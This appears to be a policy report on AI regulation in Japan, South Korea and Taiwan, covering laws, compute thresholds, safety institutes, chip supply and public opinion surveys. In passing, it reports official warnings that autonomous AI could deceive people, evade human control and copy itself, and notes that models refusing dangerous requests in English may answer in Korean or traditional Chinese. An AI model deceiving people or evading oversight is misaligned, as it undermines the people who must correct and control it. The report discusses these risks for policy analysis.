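The government is treating frontier AI as both a danger and the best defence against that danger. This makes sense for hacking, because the same ability can find a security flaw and help fix it. It would work less well for biological weapons, because even if a model can design a pathogen, a vaccine would still have to be made and delivered to hospitals.

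### What Japanese researchers say about AGI

Japan has a small community of researchers who work on keeping very capable AI in line with human intentions. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit founded in 2023, connects them with each other and with colleagues abroad. Hiroshi Yamakawa, one of the best-known Japanese researchers in the field, has long studied how to build AGI modelled on the brain. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence indefinitely and argues that they should also study how to survive alongside one, which he calls "post-singularity symbiosis". He is more pessimistic about control than most governments are, but he does not conclude that catastrophe is certain.

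ALIGN's members are self-selected, and there is little survey evidence on what Japanese AI researchers as a whole think about AGI or loss of control. Claims that Japanese researchers are calmer or more anxious than their foreign colleagues therefore rest mostly on anecdotes.

The experts closest to the government have a more practical agenda. In *JAI-Trust*, a set of slides from May 2026, Murakami (2026) describes J-AISI's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. She gives it three roles: spreading trustworthy products, speeding up innovation through standards, and helping to prevent AI incidents that threaten lives, property or national security. The third role could include loss of control, but J-AISI defines AI safety mainly in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so its published work includes little on Yamakawa's concerns.

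### Do light rules suit a country that mostly uses foreign models?

Japan has a good case for light rules on most uses of AI. The most dangerous stages of frontier development happen in American and Chinese laboratories, where Japanese inspectors have no authority. Japan can regulate how its own hospitals, banks and ministries use the finished models, but these institutions already answer to regulators who know their fields. Guidelines are also quicker to change than laws, as Japan showed when it revised its basic plan after six months. A small market with heavy rules might also get new models late, which would weaken Japan's defences against hackers.

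This case is weaker for catastrophic risks. If a foreign developer's safeguards fail, Japan suffers the consequences, and the AI Promotion Act gives it no power to demand test results or delay a release. Open-weight models make the problem worse because users can remove their safeguards.

Access to the best closed models also depends on American goodwill. Katayama got her promise on Mythos through the US Treasury. Japan is trying to match Britain's institute, but even Britain had to reassure the public in October that it would keep its early access to American models, after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). More staff would help J-AISI use such access but would not guarantee that J-AISI gets it.

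Japan has some leverage. It can make test results a condition of government contracts, and a contract to provide an AI service for 180,000 officials is valuable. It could also threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies, but that would be a drastic way to get access to a model. The second plan calls for careful government purchasing and for making Japan harder to replace, but it does not link either to access for safety testers.

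A stricter law would not be enough by itself, because the government would need people who can test models to know whether developers were obeying it. So it is sensible to build up J-AISI first, if its findings have consequences. The second plan promises a way to feed J-AISI's evaluations into rules and guidelines, but it does not say what would happen if J-AISI found a foreign model too dangerous to use in Japan.

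## How does South Korea combine an AI law with a drive for its own models?

South Korea has a binding AI law with safety duties for the largest models, and its government is paying Korean companies to build models that could compete with the leading Chinese ones. The law has had little effect on frontier AI so far. The science ministry has suspended most fines for at least a year, and no Korean model appears to be large enough to fall under the strictest duties. The government's own plans could change that in 2027.

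### When the law took effect

The AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. That date appears at the top of *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the act by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Some reports give July 2026 instead because the National Assembly amended the Act on December 30, 2025, before it came into force. According to a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), amendments that needed no further rules took effect with the Act in January, and the government scheduled the rest for July 21. The July provisions encourage public bodies to buy AI products, help disadvantaged people pay for AI services and support new research institutes, but they add no safety duties.

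### What the Act regulates

The Act regulates only high-impact, generative and high-performance AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, but the European Union had adopted similar duties earlier in 2024, the year the Korean Act passed.

AI counts as high-impact if it is used in a listed field and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The listed fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications would have to plan for the risks, be able to explain the results, protect customers, keep records and have employees supervise the system. It should also try to assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights beforehand, according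 to the law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The duties for generative AI are lighter. Companies must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and may have to label its output. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a logo or pop-up is enough for a chatbot or game, but images and videos that users can download or share need clearer labels.

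High-performance AI is the category that matters most for catastrophic risk. Kim (김, 2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists three conditions from the enforcement decree that a system must meet: its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, though the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

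### What a frontier developer must do

A developer whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. It does not need the minister's permission to release the model.

A draft notice from the summer of 2026 would add deadlines for reporting incidents. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes these deadlines in its comments to the ministry. The developer would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Within seven days of that report, it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days, explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat.

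The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users about AI, for not appointing a required Korean representative, or for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A frontier developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore be fined only if it also ignored such an order.

A foreign company with no Korean office needs a representative if, for example, its revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won ($662 million). The maximum fine would be 0.003% of that amount. During the grace period, which lasts at least through 2026, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

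### Does any model cross the threshold?

A rough calculation suggests that no Korean model does. In August 2026 the government promised the three remaining teams in its national model project about 1,000 advanced chips for the rest of the year. An official said renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to An (안, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. That price makes sense only if each team gets about 1,000 chips.

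The chips are Nvidia B200s. Each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically achieve around 40% of the maximum. Six months is about 1.57 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total for one team is:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.57 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a seventh of the threshold. Training at lower precision might double the figure, but it would still fall far short. At the original rate, a team would need about three and a half years to reach the threshold.

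The size of the models also suggests that their training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to An and Seo (안 and 서, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. Even if A.X K2 used all its parameters for every token, SK Telecom would have needed 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Models this large usually use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, which would raise the number of tokens needed to hundreds of trillions. Neither check is conclusive, because the teams also have their own chips, but a Korean model above the threshold would be a surprise.

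Some American models exceed the compute threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer with 100,000 B200 chips would reach the threshold in about two weeks. But exceeding it meets only the first condition. A frontier model plainly uses the most advanced technology, so the dispute would be over whether it could do broad and serious harm.

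The threshold could also miss dangerous models. Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with much less computing power than their American rivals, so a model with serious hacking ability could fall below the threshold.

### Is the Act too heavy or too weak?

Industry groups complain about the rules' scope and the paperwork. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that the Act's definitions are so broad that they cover ordinary tools. It calls the computing threshold blunt and says the government should judge results rather than procedures. A Korean industry official told Digital Today that there was still "a lot of confusion" about whom the Act regulates.

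BSA's most persuasive complaint is about companies that adapt somebody else's model. Under the draft notice, a company whose substantial changes bring a model under the Act takes on all the safety duties. If a Korean firm took a foreign model trained just below the threshold and trained it a little more, it would have to assess risks from the original training, which it knows very little about, while the foreign developer would have no duties. BSA wants each company to answer only for the risks it can see and control.

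BSA also considers the 24-hour deadline too short, since the EU and California generally allow 15 days. This objection is weaker, because companies at first only have to report that an incident has happened. BSA's objection to the definition of an incident is stronger. The draft covers harm to basic rights, which in the Korean constitution include property, privacy and reputation. Companies might therefore report every embarrassing chatbot answer and overwhelm the ministry with trivial cases.

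Other critics think the Act is too weak. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argues that the grace period works like a moratorium on regulation. In *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, Sangeun Lee (2025) reports complaints that the draft decree neglected human rights and left AI "effectively unregulated".

The ministry has tried to satisfy both camps. In December 2025 it refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). In March 2026 it set up a working group, which includes BSA, to review the Act. On frontier AI, the critics who call the Act weak have the better argument. Its safety duties are sensible, but a large developer could ignore them at almost no cost.

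### A safety institute that tests models after release

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, six months after Seoul hosted an international AI summit. It is part of ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and the Act gives it a legal basis. Some of its work helps Korean companies deal with foreign rules. For instance, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서* (Choi, Song and colleagues; 최, 송) explains the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

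The institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, all after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models. Five American companies take part in the US government's tests before launch. The science ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce such tests.

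In its defence, the ministry said that hardly any other government publishes evaluations of commercial models, whereas the Korean institute has published its results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. It said Britain had published such evaluations only in two joint projects with the United States. That understates Britain's record, because its institute published its tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that summer.

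Publishing test results helps customers choose a model and may embarrass a careless developer. It does much less to reduce the danger from an open-weight model that can help people attack power stations, because people everywhere may have copies by the time the institute finishes its tests. South Korea could at least start with its own national model project, where the ministry could ask the teams for early access to their models in return for the chips and data it already supplies.

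### The ethics principles of August 2026

The government's statements about the gravest risks go further than its testing for them. On August 24, 2026, it announced the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), a set of national principles that the Act allows but does not require. The document sets out three values: human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. It lists seven principles under these values, including safety, privacy and accountability. The text states that none of this is legally binding.

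In the explanatory notes, the government is more specific about danger. It warns that increasingly autonomous AI could deliberately deceive people, evade human control, and copy and spread itself regardless of what people intend. It also mentions biological risks and advanced cyberattacks. Japan's two basic plans never discuss loss of control in this way. The Korean notes advise developers to check for misuse that could cause large-scale harm, and to prepare ways to prevent, limit or respond to such dangers. But they also state that they should not be read as creating new duties.

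Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said of South Korea's AI ethics principles that "there are no sanctions for not following them" (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). He thinks industries and companies need to write concrete rules of their own. An industry official told Lee that companies have to do most of what is in the principles anyway. The government has promised checklists and guidance based on real cases, which could explain how a developer should look for deception.

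### Aiming for third place

President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third, behind the United States and China. The government's AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 treats AI as the main way to return the economy to growth. It covers twelve areas, including computing infrastructure, skilled workers, domestic models, regulatory reform and defence.

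South Korean companies already lead the world in the memory chips that AI needs. Lee also wants South Korea to adopt AI faster than any other country and to spread the benefits widely. Korean models are meant to give the country sovereign AI, the ability to build and run capable AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

The main programme so far is the national foundation model project, launched in June 2025. The ministry gives competing teams chips and data, and eliminates some teams at reviews every six months. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the models should reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models. By August 2026, Epoch AI had put models from all four remaining teams on its list of notable models. The only other 2026 models on the list came from American and Chinese companies,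 according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The listings show that the teams can train serious models, but not that those models are near the 95% target.

The review that month cut the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. No more than five points separated first from last in any category. No team scored above 30 out of 40 on the benchmarks.

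The result was controversial because the eliminated team, Motif Technologies, had the best Korean score on a leading international index, according to Lee Seung-hyun (이, 2026) in *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. Officials praised Motif's technology but said its model had done less well on usability. Favoring usability is reasonable when choosing a model for hospitals and public offices, but odd when trying to develop frontier AI, which was also a goal of the project.

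### What the Mythos 5 restriction changed

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Allies that had been negotiating for access to American models, as Japan had a month earlier, learned that they could suddenly lose it. The following month, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced that South Korea would train existing Korean models on security data to build its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes the plan as part of a wider push for AI sovereignty that includes Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU.

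Ha Jung-woo, who became the day-to-day head of the president's AI council in August, said that such controls could return at any time and that unequal access to leading models "could cause gaps in national capabilities". Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha also wanted to review whether the foundation model project was still viable, and raised the possibility of a new project for frontier models.

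The restriction gives South Korea a good reason to have some defensive capability of its own. A Korean security model does not have to match Mythos 5 to be useful, because a hospital or power company can use it to find ordinary flaws even if Washington cuts off the best tools. But a weaker model will miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find, so South Korea would still want access to American models when it could get it.

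The restriction is a weaker argument for building a whole frontier model, because South Korea plans to train one on Nvidia chips, which the United States could also restrict. South Korea would then depend on foreign hardware instead of a foreign model, though chips it already had would keep working after a ban, while access to an online model would end. It also has more bargaining power over hardware, because Nvidia needs Korean memory chips.

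### The new frontier project

The government plans to begin a separate frontier AI project in March 2027 to compete with the leading Chinese open models. It would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in equity, and participating companies would have to match the public money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest would pay for training data.

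Bae told lawmakers in October that the scale of American ambitions was one reason for the project, citing President Trump's push for "superintelligence". Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* that the ministry does not intend to adopt the word. Ha had publicly raised the idea of a frontier project a month before Trump signed his order on September 29, so the order can at most have strengthened an existing plan.

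It is unclear how the two projects fit together. The older project will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and its two finalists should be chosen in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) describes doubts about how the government will divide the work. This shift suggests that officials no longer expect the older project to reach the frontier, although Bae insists that both projects are necessary.

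The new project could also produce the first Korean model above the AI Basic Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 10,000 B200s would reach that threshold in a little over four months, and the new chips are considerably faster. The science ministry would then supervise the safety of a model it had helped finance. It would have good access to the developer, but also a reason to avoid finding problems that would delay the launch.

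### A free chatbot for 51 million people

"AI for All" is the programme that most South Koreans will notice first. It promises every resident a general-purpose chatbot and an agent for public services, both free, without usage limits and running on Korean models. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that services built on domestic models are due to launch on 15 December.

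Free access would let people who cannot afford a subscription benefit from AI, and it would give Korean developers many users. It could also make a single fault much more harmful. If the public services agent gave wrong advice about who qualifies for a benefit, millions of people might rely on it, and many would assume the government had checked it.

Henry Haggard of the Korea Economic Institute of America, in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), argues that the government can provide access simply by deciding to, but has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services. The safety institute would be an obvious place to build that capacity, but it has tested models only after release, which would be a poor precedent for a service meant for the whole population.

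## How does Taiwan approach AI while shut out of most international bodies?

Taiwan's AI law imposes duties on ministries but not on companies. The government's most distinctive worry is Chinese influence over what Taiwanese citizens read and believe. China claims the island and keeps it out of the United Nations and most other bodies where governments discuss AI. But Taiwan's factories make nearly all the world's leading AI chips, so other governments would need its help to track or limit computing power.

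Taiwan belongs to the trade forum APEC, but not to the international network of AI safety institutes. Taking part in non-governmental meetings can be difficult too. In spring 2026 the organisers of RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, cancelled it just before 2,600 people were due to gather in Zambia. Taiwan's foreign ministry blamed Chinese pressure over Taiwanese participants, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwanese officials therefore often work with one government at a time. In September the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, went to Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity with officials, think tanks and technology companies (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit*, 2026).

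### A law addressed to ministries

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on December 23, 2025, and President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on January 14, 2026. The official text, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* (人工智慧基本法, 2026), has only 20 articles. It sets seven principles for the government's AI policy, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs summarises in English under the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. AI should serve society fairly and sustainably, and people should be able to oversee it. Those who build and use it should protect personal data, guard their systems against attack, label AI output where appropriate and avoid discrimination, and someone must be accountable for the results.

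The Chinese name of the security principle pairs *anquan* with a separate word for information security, so it is less ambiguous than most official Chinese texts on the subject.

The National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority. The Ministry of Digital Affairs classifies risks and supplies testing tools, and every other ministry regulates AI in its own field. The premier chairs a national AI strategy committee, which must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting in an emergency.

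Li and Hsiung point out in *AI Watch* that the Act "does not impose any obligations on the private sector". Companies will have new duties only if ministries write them into other rules. Under Article 11, where the rules on AI conflict with other regulations, officials should give priority to new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles.

Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses of AI and to set up compensation or insurance. It exempts research until someone tests the results in real conditions or sells them. This exemption makes sense for a university prototype, but a very capable model could do damage while still in the laboratory that built it. China's 2023 regulation has a similar gap.

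Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends the law to Taiwan's neighbours. It's too early to tell whether the law is a good model, because ministries have until January 2028 to write or amend the rules that will give it force.

### How the risk classification works

The digital ministry published its *AI Risk Classification Framework* (人工智慧風險分類框架, 2026) on July 7. Ministries must follow it when they write their rules. Suppose hospitals want an AI agent that adjusts patients' drips. The health ministry would go through four steps:

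1. **List the use.** Officials describe what the agent does, what technology it relies on and whom it affects.
2. **Identify the risks.** They compare it with a table of 20 types of risk. Here they would probably tick security flaws, excessive trust in AI and agents that exceed their authority.
3. **Assess the harm.** They ask whether the agent could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. They must ignore existing safeguards at this stage. A drip that delivers the wrong dose can kill, so the use is high-risk.
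4. **Respond.** They check how far existing rules on medical devices cover the danger and fill any gaps. They can require disclosure, outside audits or approval before use. For a high-risk use they must also require warnings and settle who is liable. If current technology can't make a use that threatens lives or national security acceptably safe, they must restrict or ban it.

Ignoring safeguards in the third step is sensible, because otherwise a ministry could label a dangerous system low-risk because of a safety measure that later fails. But officials must also weigh what the country would lose by not using AI, and the ministry tells them to put support and guidance first.

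The framework goes further on the gravest risks than Japan's basic plans do. Its table of 20 risk types includes AI that can deceive people, acquire resources by itself or develop new abilities, and the framework warns of large-scale damage if somebody misuses such a system or loses control of it. It also covers groups of AI agents that trigger one another's actions faster than people can intervene. Most of the 20 types closely match categories in the AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which shows that Taiwan can use foreign research even when it is excluded from international meetings. However, one MIT category includes both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, while the Taiwanese version covers only cyberattacks. The framework mentions help in obtaining controlled dangerous substances only as an example in an appendix.

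The bigger problem is that ministries assess uses of AI in their own fields, while the worst dangers may come from a general-purpose model. The health ministry can examine a hospital's AI agent, and the financial regulator can examine an AI loan program. Neither has an obvious reason to check whether a Chinese or American model can help somebody build a biological weapon. The digital ministry could do this, but the framework doesn't assign the job to anyone.

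### What the government did in 2026

Ministries first addressed more familiar harms. In March the digital ministry released studies the legislature had requested on how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality. The experts involved ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in all three areas, according to the Central News Agency's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估* (中央社, 2026). In June the broadcasting regulator advised news programmes to disclose AI-generated content.

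Under the premier's timetable, reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026), government agencies had until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and then a year to set up internal controls.

At the strategy committee's first meeting on June 23, Premier Cho Jung-tai said that Taiwan's goal was sovereign AI and that the government expected to spend more than NT$130 billion (about $4.1 billion) over four years on computing power, skills, applications and Taiwanese models (三立新聞網, 2026, *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議*). Cho often says that "computing power is national power" (Newtalk, September 2026). His own digital ministry lists the race for an AI advantage as a risk, because companies and countries may deploy systems before testing them properly.

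### The factories behind the computing power

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This figure understates TSMC's importance for AI because it also covers other chips, such as those in phones and cars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the company makes "almost every leading AI chip". TSMC also controls nearly all packaging done by the main method for these chips, which joins the processor to its fast memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

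This concentration would help governments track computing power. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes for each customer and how many chips it packages, so an inspector with those records could work out how many AI chips it produces each quarter. Designers such as Nvidia would report who bought the chips, and data centres would report how many they had installed. If the totals didn't match, the inspector would know that chips had gone missing. TSMC's records would be much better than Epoch AI's quarterly production estimates, which draw on company accounts and other data and are quite uncertain.

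Such a register could support rules on very large training runs. A run would need a cluster of thousands of advanced chips to pass a threshold like South Korea's within months, so a government would mainly need to know about clusters of that size. But the register would not show how the chips were used, and it would omit chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei.

Chipmakers can also be deceived about their customers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI product and found a processor made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had made a matching chip for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and stopped supplying it. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its own control list, so Taiwanese exporters now need a government licence to supply them.

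Taiwan has less freedom to use this leverage than its market share suggests. Its factories depend on American designs and on machines that contain American technology, which lets the United States apply its export controls to TSMC. Taiwan also relies on American weapons, and chips are its most valuable export. It could hardly cut off a large American customer for training a dangerous model unless the US government agreed. In practice, Taiwan would contribute by enforcing limits that others had negotiated. It would open company records, admit inspectors and prosecute people who lied about where chips were going.

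Taiwan's status would therefore complicate a US–China agreement on computing power. Beijing would need figures from factories under a government it does not recognise, and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. TSMC could perhaps report to a technical body as a company. Taiwan could also take part as a separate customs territory, as it does in the World Trade Organization. Either arrangement would provide the data, but Taiwan would have little say over rules for its most important industry unless the negotiators consulted it.

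### Chinese models and "cognitive warfare"

The digital ministry's table of risks includes "cognitive warfare", meaning organised attempts to change what people believe and how they make decisions. It describes AI-generated text, automated accounts and deepfakes that interfere with elections and weaken trust in democracy. China's minister of state security used the same term in September for what he fears AI could do to China. But he was talking about the security of one-party rule, while Taiwan's government wants to protect open elections.

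On January 31, 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use the company's products. The cabinet confirmed a ban for the public sector a few days later. Officials cited censorship and the risk of data reaching China. Citizens can still use the chatbot.

An agency that ran DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own computers could keep its data in Taiwan, but the model's political bias would remain. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published tests of five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's. The bureau reported that some answers described Taiwan as governed by China's central government or denied that Taiwan had a head of state. The bureau has an obvious interest in such findings, but they are consistent with Alex Colville's tests and China's rules for chatbots.

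Bias can also get into Taiwanese models. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institution, withdrew an experimental model after users found that it gave China's national day instead of Taiwan's. The model had been trained partly on material from mainland China. Text in the simplified characters used there is far more plentiful than text from Taiwan, so a developer who collects Chinese text without filtering it by source will get mostly the mainland's view.

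This is a good argument for the government's own model, TAIDE, and for collecting Taiwanese data. A chatbot for Taiwanese schools should know who governs the island, even if it doesn't match the best American model. A local model won't protect people from fake videos, though. In July Academia Sinica's president warned that many people lack the knowledge to judge AI-generated information, and said the institution was preparing policy proposals (Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan's looming AI literacy gap risks fueling misinformation*).

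The military danger is harder to see in Taiwan's AI policy because the risk framework leaves military systems to defence law. Many Taiwanese hope that the chip factories deter an attack, since a war would also deprive China of their products. The most advanced AI chips offer less protection because American export controls already largely keep them from China. If Beijing believed those chips were about to give the United States a decisive military advantage, it might even see a reason to stop their production. American support is also uncertain. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump said he had not decided whether to approve a large arms package for Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026).

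### Asking citizens about AI

Taiwan has more experience than its neighbours in asking citizens to help write technology policy. In March 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of celebrities in advertisements, the digital ministry held an online assembly on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The ministry texted about 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who volunteered, so that the group resembled the population. They discussed the problem in groups of about ten on a Stanford University platform with an automated moderator.

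More than 85% of the participants supported the resulting proposals, according to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time. One proposal was to make platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share liability for victims' losses if they publish unverified ones. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar provisions. The assembly probably helped, but Taiwan was already under heavy pressure to act against fraud, so the law might have passed anyway.

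Random invitations are better than an open online poll, where organised groups can skew the results. But people who spend hours discussing AI are probably more interested in politics than those who ignore the invitation. Fake advertisements also suited the method, because most participants had seen them. An assembly on losing control of AI would depend much more on briefings from experts, who disagree with each other about the subject.

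### Could Taiwan, Japan and South Korea test models together?

An opinion article in Taiwan News proposes that the three democracies cooperate on evaluating advanced AI. It argues that each wants to become the third AI power and keeps its rules light for fear that companies will prefer a neighbour, and that shared safeguards would reduce this fear.

Cooperation would begin with an annual meeting of working-level officials, held in Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul in turn. Technical groups would then agree on standards for advanced models and a way to report serious incidents across borders. Pairs of countries would also run their own projects, which could gradually merge. Japan and Taiwan, for instance, could extend their chip partnership to testing AI.

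Taiwan News treats Chip 4, a semiconductor group that the United States proposed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2022, as a warning. Political tensions and Chinese pressure kept the group from achieving much. Japan and South Korea have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and a formal three-way body would invite retaliation from Beijing. The article therefore recommends working through the semi-official offices that already handle relations with Taiwan, and holding meetings where officials attend informally or leave the talking to researchers.

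Even that might be risky. After Prime Minister Takaichi said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. South Korea exports a lot to China and has been more cautious than Japan about Taiwan. Its government may see little reason to annoy Beijing over model tests it could run with Japan alone.

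The article overstates how much competition among the three governments explains weak safeguards. The most dangerous models they use come from American and Chinese laboratories, which would not change their training just because Taipei and Seoul had agreed on a standard. The three also have little testing capacity to pool, since Japan's institute is small and South Korea's gets access to models only after release.

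Researchers could save effort by sharing test results. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and American testers are less likely to check those languages. Researchers could exchange such tests without a treaty or a joint institution. The most sensitive questions, such as those about pathogens, would need secure handling, which would be difficult to arrange without the governments' help.

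## What do the publics of East Asia think of AI?

People in China tell pollsters that they trust and welcome AI far more than Americans or Europeans do. South Koreans use AI heavily and find it exciting, but they are among the most likely in the world to expect it to destroy jobs. Opinion in Japan is lukewarm and closely resembles opinion in Germany. Pollsters have hardly ever asked people in the region about extinction or loss of control, so very little is known about how the public there sees the most serious risks.

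### The main surveys

Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. Respondents can agree with both. Its AI Monitor for 2026 found that 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea were excited (Ipsos, 2026). It describes Japan as "different again", with lower levels. In Australia, 36% were excited and 67% nervous.

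Pew Research Center, an American non-profit, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults surveyed in 24 countries from January to April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans surveyed that June. Pew telephoned people in Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain, which reaches some people who would never join an online panel. It did not survey China or Taiwan.

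Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its survey between February 8 and May 13, 2026, interviewing 42,151 people in 36 countries, again including Japan and South Korea but not China or Taiwan. Its September report on AI, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), appears to use the same interviews plus interviews from the United States.

Edelman, an American public relations firm, polled five countries on AI in October 2025, and China was the only one in East Asia. Edelman (2025) asked people to rate their feelings about the growing use of AI on a five-point scale, and counted the top two points as embracing it and the bottom two as rejecting it. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* gives results on trust from the same poll. Edelman also runs a yearly online survey of 28 countries, including China, Japan and South Korea,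 which measures trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. Edelman (2026) averages the four into a single index.

The table compares the results with those for the United States and two European countries. All figures except the index are percentages, and a dash means the pollster did not cover the country.

| | China | Japan | South Korea | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
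|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace / reject growing use of AI, 2025 (Edelman) | 54 / 10 | – | – | 17 / 49 | 16 / 42 | 18 / 46 |
| Trust AI, 2025 (Telum Media) | 87 | – | – | 32 | 39 | 36 |
| More excited / equally both / more concerned, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | – | 16 / 55 / 28 | 22 / 61 / 16 | 10 / 38 / 50 | 17 / 53 / 29 | 13 / 46 / 39 |
| Trust own country to regulate AI, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | – | 41 | 55 | 44 | 70 | 57 |
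| General trust index, 2026 (Edelman) | 80 | 38 | 46 | 47 | 44 | 44 |

The largest academic study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is older. It covers 47 countries and was done with the accounting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people were surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025, and over half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Most of the interviews took place before DeepSeek became famous, so the study is a poor guide to opinion in East Asia today.

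### China: enthusiasm with some worry about jobs

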